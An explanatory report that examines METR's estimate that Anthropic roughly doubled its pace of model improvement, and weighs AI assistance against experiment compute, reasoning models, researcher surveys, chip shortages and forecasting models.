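According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, past estimates of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the team member's work.

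A large acceleration would have surprised METR beforehand, because improvements get harder to find and much of AI's progress comes from growing compute. METR reasoned that overall progress could speed up a lot only if some other input grew remarkably fast.

METR measured the pace of progress by comparing how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, scores would rise almost as much in one year as they would have in two years at the earlier rate.

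The result depends on how METR analysed the data, and alternative choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October.

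METR estimates that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AECI focuses on work whose answers a program can check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. The earlier growth rate may also have been unusually low. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

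Anthropic's private estimate of how much its research had sped up was close to METR's. Its public risk report of August put the speedup below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the confidential version gave a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. A separate METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement between METR and Anthropic is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be, because both relied on Anthropic's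 data.

### What METR found about compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still account for much of the ordinary pace, but something else must explain why the pace roughly doubled. METR guesses that AI itself is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. Other causes probably contributed heavily in late 2025.

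AI contributed mostly by assisting human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses ratings from the company's own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

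METR also looked for limits that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. METR has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. If correct, the finding would be strong evidence against the claim that a hardware shortage holds up research.

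The finding also applies to a company that is adding hardware quickly. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic has signed contracts for about $800 billion of AI chips. A company with such plans may never run short of compute for experiments, yet its research could still slow considerably if the supply of chips stopped growing. METR's finding therefore does not settle what would happen in a software intelligence explosion, which by definition takes place on existing hardware.

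The bottleneck finding is harder for outsiders to check than almost anything else in the study. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his reasons in full.

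METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic ended this check before METR reached a conclusion. The check might not have separated experiments from final training runs, but it would have given outsiders some independent information about how Anthropic used its compute.

### A second cause: the late arrival of reasoning models

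An explanation that requires no help from AI competes with METR's guess of 80 percent. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar jump a year earlier. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, and that change is visible in the public index.

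Each company's rate of improvement has doubled only once. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The blogger therefore suspects that Anthropic's jump also came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

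This would help explain why the acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR counts every developer. OpenAI's jump came early in the period METR used as its baseline, so including OpenAI makes the baseline faster. The explanation also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is weaker for the following year, since a one-off change in training should raise the growth rate once and then leave it steady. The newest unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, so the acceleration may be continuing, but a difference that small is well within the margin of error. Another year of scores should make it much easier to tell which explanation is right.

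### Tadepalli's reply

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute explains a large part of the acceleration METR attributed to AI. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, their company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them.

He calculates the effect with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

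speed of software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is experiment compute. This is the Cobb-Douglas case of the production function that economists use for AI research. The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI makes the researchers *K* times as productive. On the same chips, progress becomes *K*^0.55 times as fast.
2. Each chip is now more valuable, because the company has more ideas waiting for a test. In the formula, the value of an extra chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If chips cost the same as before and progress is worth as much as before, the company should add chips until the old ratio returns. It then has *K* times the experiment compute.
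3. The extra compute multiplies the speed by a further *K*^0.45. Together, the two effects make progress *K* times as fast.

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of this gain and compute for 45 percent. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 percent and attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to experiment compute. The remaining 20 percent comes from other causes.

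If progress has doubled, AI and the compute that follows it account for a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. The researchers are 1.74 times as productive and have 1.74 times the experiment compute. Labour contributes a factor of 1.36, compute 1.28 and everything else 1.15, which multiply to 2.

By the same figures, AI assistance without the extra experiment compute would have made progress 1.56 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Without the AI assistance, the company would have had no reason to buy the extra compute, and progress would have been 1.15 times as fast. AI could therefore be responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration even if almost half of that share also depended on hardware. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, Tadepalli suggests that METR may have calculated AI's share this way.

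The calculation assumes that extra compute always costs the same. In practice, a company has to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. The company would then add less compute, and AI's share of what labour and compute achieve together would be larger. Tadepalli finds that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute for that share to reach 80 percent. By the formula, AI would still account for only 64 percent of the whole acceleration. If thought and experiments are complements, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 75 percent even when the cost quadruples with each doubling.

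Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to where they had become more useful. For AI's share to be 80 percent, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli considers this implausible because he expects leading companies to review their compute allocation every month.

The weights in the formula are also uncertain, but other evidence would reduce AI's share. AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests that labour's weight should be below one half. With a weight of one third, the share of salaries that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI would account for only 27 percent of the acceleration.

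The main weakness of Tadepalli's argument is that he infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, without data on how much it used. Downing reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. But a six-month total does not show how fast research use was growing. Experiment compute already had to grow before October 2025 to keep up the old pace while ideas became harder to find, and Tadepalli's argument holds only if it grew faster than that.

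Anthropic could probably have afforded this. In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Anthropic's long-run revenue growth at about tenfold per year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and noted that revenue pays for compute. Anthropic has also proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate compute. Quarterly figures for the compute used in experiments alone would allow a direct test of Tadepalli's assumption.

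On his reading, METR's statement that experiment compute was not a bottleneck is true because Anthropic can buy as much as it needs. Some of the employees METR interviewed gave accounts that support this. One said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, which takes about ten times as many tests. Another said that coding no longer held researchers back and that only ideas and compute did. If extra experiments produced a large part of the acceleration, a legal cap on experiment compute, such as the one the AI Futures Project has proposed, would slow AI development more than one would expect from METR's 80 percent.

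### Why faster researchers do not make research equally fast

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects on productivity than METR measured. In informal polls in October 2026, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the average estimate for Claude Mythos 5 had been about half that. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

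Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it, including programs they would not have bothered with before. Coding is also only one part of a researcher's job. Meetings, reading and deciding what to try next take about as long as before, which limits the overall gain (Amdahl's law).

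Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate from the eightfold rise in code how much each researcher's total output had risen. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old. Under that assumption, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is strong.

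People's estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median answer was that AI tools made participants three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference would make sense if AI speeds up minor tasks the most. Participants put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR saw reasons to think that even these answers were too high, and its own staff's answers were at the low end.

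METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own previous research on how badly people answer such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a much-quoted claim that Claude Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Taken literally, the claim would mean that Anthropic finds its AI systems as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including the hours spent in meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely and gives a rough guess of about 1.55 times.

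Even a correct figure for researchers would overstate the effect on research, because their experiments still need chips. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to the various estimates, on the assumption that each one describes all research labour and that experiment compute stays the same:

| Estimate | Speedup of researchers | Speedup of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.3 |
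| METR's survey, value of work in March 2026 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Claim about Claude Mythos | 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

Researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of software progress with the same experiment compute. If experiment compute grew along with their productivity, as Tadepalli expects, they would only have to be twice as productive.

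The requirement may be higher than that, because better methods are only one source of AI progress. Before the acceleration, training compute across the whole field grew 3.6 times per year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0 times, according to Epoch AI. On a logarithmic scale, methods therefore supplied 46 percent of the growth in effective compute. If Anthropic's mix was similar, AECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and training compute grew no faster than before, then methods had to improve almost three times as fast as before to raise the total pace by a factor of 1.9.

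If compute for experiments had stayed the same, this acceleration would have required researchers to be about seven times as productive, which is more than any of the outside estimates allow. If that compute had grown in proportion, three times as productive would have been enough. So either Anthropic ran many more experiments, its employees' claims are closer to the truth than outsiders believe, or something other than faster research raised the scores, such as the late arrival of reasoning models. The calculation uses industry-wide figures rather than Anthropic's own, but it makes it harder to believe that AI assistance produced the acceleration without more hardware for experiments.

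### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and to organisational investment.

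Google DeepMind automated much of its coding without any visible change in its overall pace, then produced an above-trend model after adding compute, as one would expect if writing code was never the main constraint. Since it increased its investment at the same time, the effect of compute alone is unknown. The comparison with Anthropic is also inexact, because the two companies use different indexes and may use AI differently.

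Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published a month later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported. Both statements can be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace. That help would be a major factor in its gains without accelerating them. AI may also have become more useful since the October report. But the report is better evidence on whether progress had sped up, because it had figures to support it.

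Records of daily work inside AI companies support a cautious view of what AI assistance can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, and Naam finds that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecast. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable detail, so his evidence does not contradict METR's estimate, which concerns Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks. It is, however, a reason not to assume that those scores show how much research AI can take over.

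### Rationing chips among researchers

Even a company that spends billions of dollars on compute cannot run every experiment its researchers propose, so it has to choose which projects get chips. Some researchers have left over these decisions. Andrew Dai left Google over an idea he could not get the compute to test. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google after a cut in his allocation. These departures show that a shortage of compute can stop a project even at one of the companies with the most chips, and even when the researcher has an outstanding record.

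When a company denies chips to one project, the chips go to another, so a shortage in one project does not show that the field as a whole is moving more slowly. Suppose a laboratory has ten proposals and enough compute for six. If its managers judge well, the four that have to wait are the least promising, and enough chips for all ten would add less to progress than the rise from six to ten suggests. If they judge badly, one of the four might have been as important as the Transformer. When a researcher leaves over such a decision, outsiders can tell that the researcher disagreed with the ranking, but not who was right. The researcher can also take the idea to a company that has chips for it, in which case the idea is only delayed.

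AI assistance can make the queue for compute longer while research speeds up. Suppose researchers at the same laboratory now make 30 proposals instead of ten, and the company has doubled its experiment compute, so it can run 12 of them. It rejects 60 percent of the proposals, up from 40 percent, but runs twice as many experiments. Its researchers would have good reason to complain more about compute, even though they were learning faster. Waiting time is therefore a poor measure of how much progress the company is losing. The company could measure this better by running a random sample of the rejected proposals and comparing their results with those of the approved projects.

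## Surveys and interviews with researchers

When surveyed about their own projects, most AI researchers report a shortage of skilled people or data more often than a shortage of computing power. But they usually rank computing power first when asked what has driven progress in AI as a whole.

### The CSET survey of 2022

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers in the United States in June and July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample. CSET collected the addresses of 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and of 3,894 people with technical AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, a response rate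 below 2 percent if everyone on both lists was invited. Of those who completed the survey, 67 percent worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

Ninety percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project of the previous five years, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. A project can depend on something its team already has in abundance, so a question about how respondents would spend extra money comes closer to measuring scarcity. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52 percent said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

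Over the previous two years, respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute. On a separate question, 43 percent said they had never rejected a project for that reason, but this answer may understate the shortage. One respondent wanted more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Researchers who choose projects this way have few to reject for lack of compute, but they might work on different problems if they had more.

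University and industry researchers gave similar answers. Academics had spent less money on their most compute-intensive project but reported about as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). GPU-hours don't account for chip speed, so academics may have used slower chips. Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had outgrown their access to it, but were not significantly more worried that a shortage would limit their future contributions.

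The respondents who already used the most compute worried most about getting enough. There were few of them, so Gelles and colleagues merged the two highest categories, which together covered everything above 50,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which reach that total in about a day. The survey therefore provides little information about the people who train the largest models. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was constraining progress towards more general models, but conclude that this affected only a small minority of researchers. That minority may have more influence on when AGI arrives than everyone else in the sample.

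The same respondents ranked the inputs differently when the question concerned the whole field. The table shows how many strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI progress over the past decade, or would do so over the next:

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
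| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents thus expected algorithms to overtake compute. Epoch AI's measurements show that training compute and algorithmic efficiency grew at similar rates between 2020 and 2025, so neither is clearly ahead yet. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?* reported in 2023 that the computing needs of the largest models were growing more slowly than before. Growth did slow, from a factor of about 11.5 per year in a 2018 OpenAI analysis to 3.6 per year in Epoch AI's measurements. But even at the slower rate, the largest training run becomes 600 times as large in five years.

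### Half as much of each input

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) includes the survey question closest to the dispute over hardware. Machine learning researchers estimated how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been if one input had been scarcer over the past decade. Each participant received three of the question's five versions at random.

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress | Answers |
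|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |

The question changes one input at a time and measures every effect in the same unit. By this measure, cheaper hardware mattered more than the number of researchers. The changes to hardware costs and researcher numbers are roughly comparable in size. If hardware costs had fallen only fivefold, a laboratory with the same budget would have had half as many machines midway through the decade and a quarter as many at the end.

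The figure for algorithms is harder to interpret. Researchers develop better algorithms partly by running experiments, so a loss of 50 percent does not measure only the value of insight.

Respondents also seem to have answered loosely. Their median estimate of lost progress was smaller for halving the funding than for halving the machines. It should have been at least as large, since half the funding would pay for about half as many machines and half as many people. The wording may have contributed, because the hardware question included 75 percent as a possible answer, while the highest figure in the question about researchers was 50 percent.

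*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that repeated the question. The survey had 2,778 respondents, 15 percent of the researchers contacted, but only some respondents received this question. They again thought that a slower fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most. They thought that less researcher effort and less progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least, whereas in 2016 algorithms had tied with hardware for the largest effect.

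However, the estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together, which Grace and colleagues regard as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. They also received more answers of 0 and 100 percent than they expected, and suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question.

In a 2019 survey that Gelles and colleagues cite, most experts predicted that unlimited compute would speed up progress by at least 50 percent. If the only effect were to eliminate waiting for machines, a 50 percent speedup would imply that waiting took up a third of the time.

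### Interviews about automated research

Surveys of past progress cannot show what would limit research once AI does most of the thinking. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) of Epoch AI asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities open-ended questions about their daily work and how AI might automate it, and looked for recurring themes. Participants said forming hypotheses was vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging took much longer, even for senior researchers. One had spent at least a month writing different versions of a single model component.

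All eight researchers expected the automation of engineering to have the largest effect on AI research over the next five years. Compute came up only as one possible obstacle, because AI agents might need a lot of it, especially if they ran their own experiments.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* is based on interviews that Forethought conducted in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described a company with 30 fast-thinking AI copies of each employee and compute that kept growing at its recent rate. Davidson and Houlden later modelled almost the same company, but without that growth in compute. Most of the five said that the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, which depends on compute. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for machines.

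The two sets of interviews are compatible because Owen's participants described work in which people wrote the code, while Forethought's imagined that thinking and coding were already abundant. By 2026, one Anthropic employee was describing a similar shift in practice, with ideas and compute as the remaining limits.

Researchers interviewed by Forethought guessed that AI progress in the scenario would be 2 to 20 times as fast. The economic calculations gave about 4 or 15 times, depending on how easily thought can replace compute. Both results fall within the researchers' range, so the interviews do not help to choose between them.

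The interviewees disagreed about how much better AI researchers could be at choosing experiments. One said that people already choose well and that noisy results limit further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that AI researchers might run more of those.

Small experiments take more time to code than to run, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But one interviewee warned that some methods work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for instance, might not have improved GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Another said that adjusting finished models was limited more by talent than by compute, so abundant AI labour could produce many more specialised models on existing hardware.

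Forethought found the five researchers through its professional contacts. It considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Their emphasis on compute is more notable for that reason, since people with such expectations might have had reason to understate this constraint.

### The poll of eight researchers

Tom Davidson of Forethought cited a survey of eight researchers done for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress. The researchers' median guess was that a company would make progress six times as fast if all its employees were as good as its best one.

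The question is relevant to AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimates how long humans alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next, and then how much AI would speed up the work. One of these levels is an AI that matches the best human researchers in the field, works faster than they do, and is cheap enough for a company to run many copies.

If the company's compute stays the same, a sixfold speedup would take 26 times as much labour under Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55. If the eight researchers are right, either the best employee is worth about 26 median employees, or good judgement saves more compute than the formula allows.

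Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, described the survey differently. According to the passage on Astral Codex Ten, the authors asked researchers how much faster research would go with many AI helpers but the same compute, and most said "somewhat faster". Few people would describe a sixfold speedup that way, so he may have had another question in mind. Both answers could be right, because more helpers produce more ideas to test, while better colleagues may need fewer tests.

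### The workshop of July 2025

Experts also disagreed when they could question one another. In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on automated AI research with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a day and a half of discussion, not a poll, so it does not report how many people held each view. Participants with strong opinions mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off early.

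Possible bottlenecks included compute, tasks that AI cannot learn to do, and a lack of data from real work. In a scenario that Toner and colleagues call a "fizzle", AI takes over more and more of the research, but the available compute and other inputs yield too little improvement to sustain the acceleration. In their "expanding pie" scenario, progress may be very fast, but researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. A company could therefore automate all the tasks its researchers perform today and still need people.

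Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the disagreement in advance, because both sides can explain away results they did not expect. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one person sees a basic limit to its intelligence and another sees poor software tools that developers will soon replace.

A queue of experiments waiting for chips could also be either a lasting limit or a temporary problem that better-chosen tests would solve. Cunningham and colleagues proposed a randomised experiment with labour and compute, which would provide evidence that is harder to dismiss.

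### How far to trust the answers

CSET's respondents ranked talent first in their own projects but compute first in the field's past progress. This could be because researchers notice the shortages that affect them directly. A team without a good programmer notices every day, but may not think about the compute that another company used to build the model it is adapting.

More chips would be useful to heavy users of compute, but their demand also does not show how much faster the field would advance with more chips. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers may choose methods that need a lot of compute and then worry about getting enough.

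The studies with the most relevant questions have the smallest samples. Forethought interviewed five people, and Owen and the AI Futures Project each interviewed eight. A pilot survey by METR (2025) on how much automated research would accelerate progress had 18 participants. Larger samples reduce random error but not the effect of wording. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast for human-level AI was 17 years away when researchers named the year in which it would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

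Opinions also go out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent of one version of the set soon after the survey closed.

Only two of Owen's eight participants expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions. About two years later, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, though people still steered most of the changes. In 2022, CSET's respondents said they would spend extra money first on staff, including programmers. AI now does much of that work, so some respondents might buy compute instead.

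## Forecasts under limited compute

Researchers can say that chips are scarce, but not how many years the shortage will delay artificial general intelligence. To estimate the delay, forecasters project how much computing power AI companies will have, then assume how strongly progress depends on it. They disagree much more about this assumption than about the projected supply.

### Chips, memory and power in late 2026

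The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and the chips sold by the end of 2025 had a combined capacity equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Growth will probably slow, because total capacity cannot grow faster for long than the capacity of newly sold chips, which has grown 2.5-fold per year since 2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

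Leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's working AI chips at 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. It calculates that if this share starts at 20 percent and rises by a third each year, it will reach about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. After that, the two companies can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Continuing to quadruple each year would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending annually, from a level already close to 1 percent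 of world output.

Rising rental prices show that chips are scarce. An H100 on a one-year contract costs 60 percent more per hour than a year ago, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that the hourly price of one of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months in spring 2026. Large blocks of chips cost even more per chip. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, about twice the going hourly rate according to the blog post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*.

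Several shortages contribute to these prices. By April 2026, the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold most of their output for the year, and Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* forecast that demand would exceed supply for at least three more years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, was running its best factories at full capacity, and a new one takes two to three years to build. Its customers want it to build faster. The five largest cloud companies have tripled their capital spending since 2024, while some 50 leading hardware suppliers have raised theirs by only half, partly because they fear being left with idle factories. Electricity is also scarce. The head of the cloud company Vultr said in the spring that buyers had claimed all the power available through 2026, and an analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage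 Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) also cited limits on the electricity grid.

Slower growth in chip supply could delay the largest training runs by nearly three years. Epoch AI once estimated that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4, released in July 2025. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold per year, it will reach that level in spring 2029. If it grows only 2.5-fold per year, as chip sales do, it will reach that level in early 2032.

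### How customers compete with experiments

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Traffic through the service that businesses use to reach OpenAI's models rose from 6 billion tokens per minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March, an annual rate of roughly sevenfold. By comparison, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year measured. OpenAI's traffic may have grown faster than the market's, but the rise in rental prices also suggests that demand was outpacing capacity.

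A chip running a model for customers cannot run an experiment at the same time. Inference accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half of its compute in 2025. Its total computing power quadrupled, but the part left for research and training grew only about 2.7-fold. If the total now tripled and inference used three quarters of it, the computing power for research and training would grow by 50 percent.

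*Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* argues that compute is likely to become much more expensive. Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold per year, while AI companies' compute grows about threefold. For both to continue, a company has to earn a higher margin, pay more for compute and pass on the cost, or use a larger share of its compute to serve customers. Companies would rather not give up research compute, because they expect their present models to look poor within a year and need better ones to sell. If one H100 could do a software engineer's work, it would be worth more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times its present rent. At such prices, universities and small companies would have to give up many experiments even while the number of chips kept growing.

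Revenue from customers also pays for new chips, so a successful company's shortage of compute for research may be temporary. Anthropic still devoted most of its compute to research in the first half of 2026. Projects that take a long time to produce results are most at risk of losing compute. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, has complained that long-term research there gets too little.

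Training runs can keep growing for a while after the supply of chips slows down, because companies can give training a larger share of the chips they have. That leaves a smaller share for experiments, which is harder to notice while each new model is still much larger than the last. In 2025, Epoch AI assumed that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of chips would add a year to the time needed to obtain more. It calculated that companies could still enlarge their training runs fivefold per year for another year or two by shifting chips to training.

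### How forecasting models treat hardware

Tom Davidson's compute-centred model of 2023 was the best-known successor to Cotra's biological anchors. Like her model, it projected when developers could afford the necessary training, but it added a feedback loop. As AGI gets closer, AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including research on chips and software, so both improve faster. Hardware still largely determined the date, because the model measured the distance to AGI in compute.

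The AI Futures Project's current model treats experiment compute as a separate input to research. It forecasts when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, and how long progress will then take to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at intellectual work. The modellers polled AI researchers to estimate how strongly research effort responds to experiment compute. In the model, ten times the experiment compute produces about 2.5 times the research effort, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.4, close to the 0.45 in Ryan Greenblatt's formula. A hundred times the coding labour only about doubles research effort, and no amount can raise it more than 15-fold.

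The effect of a compute limit depends greatly on when it begins. With one set of parameters, the model predicts that AI will take over all coding in 2030. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, it moves only to March 2031, because by then companies have nearly all the compute they need.

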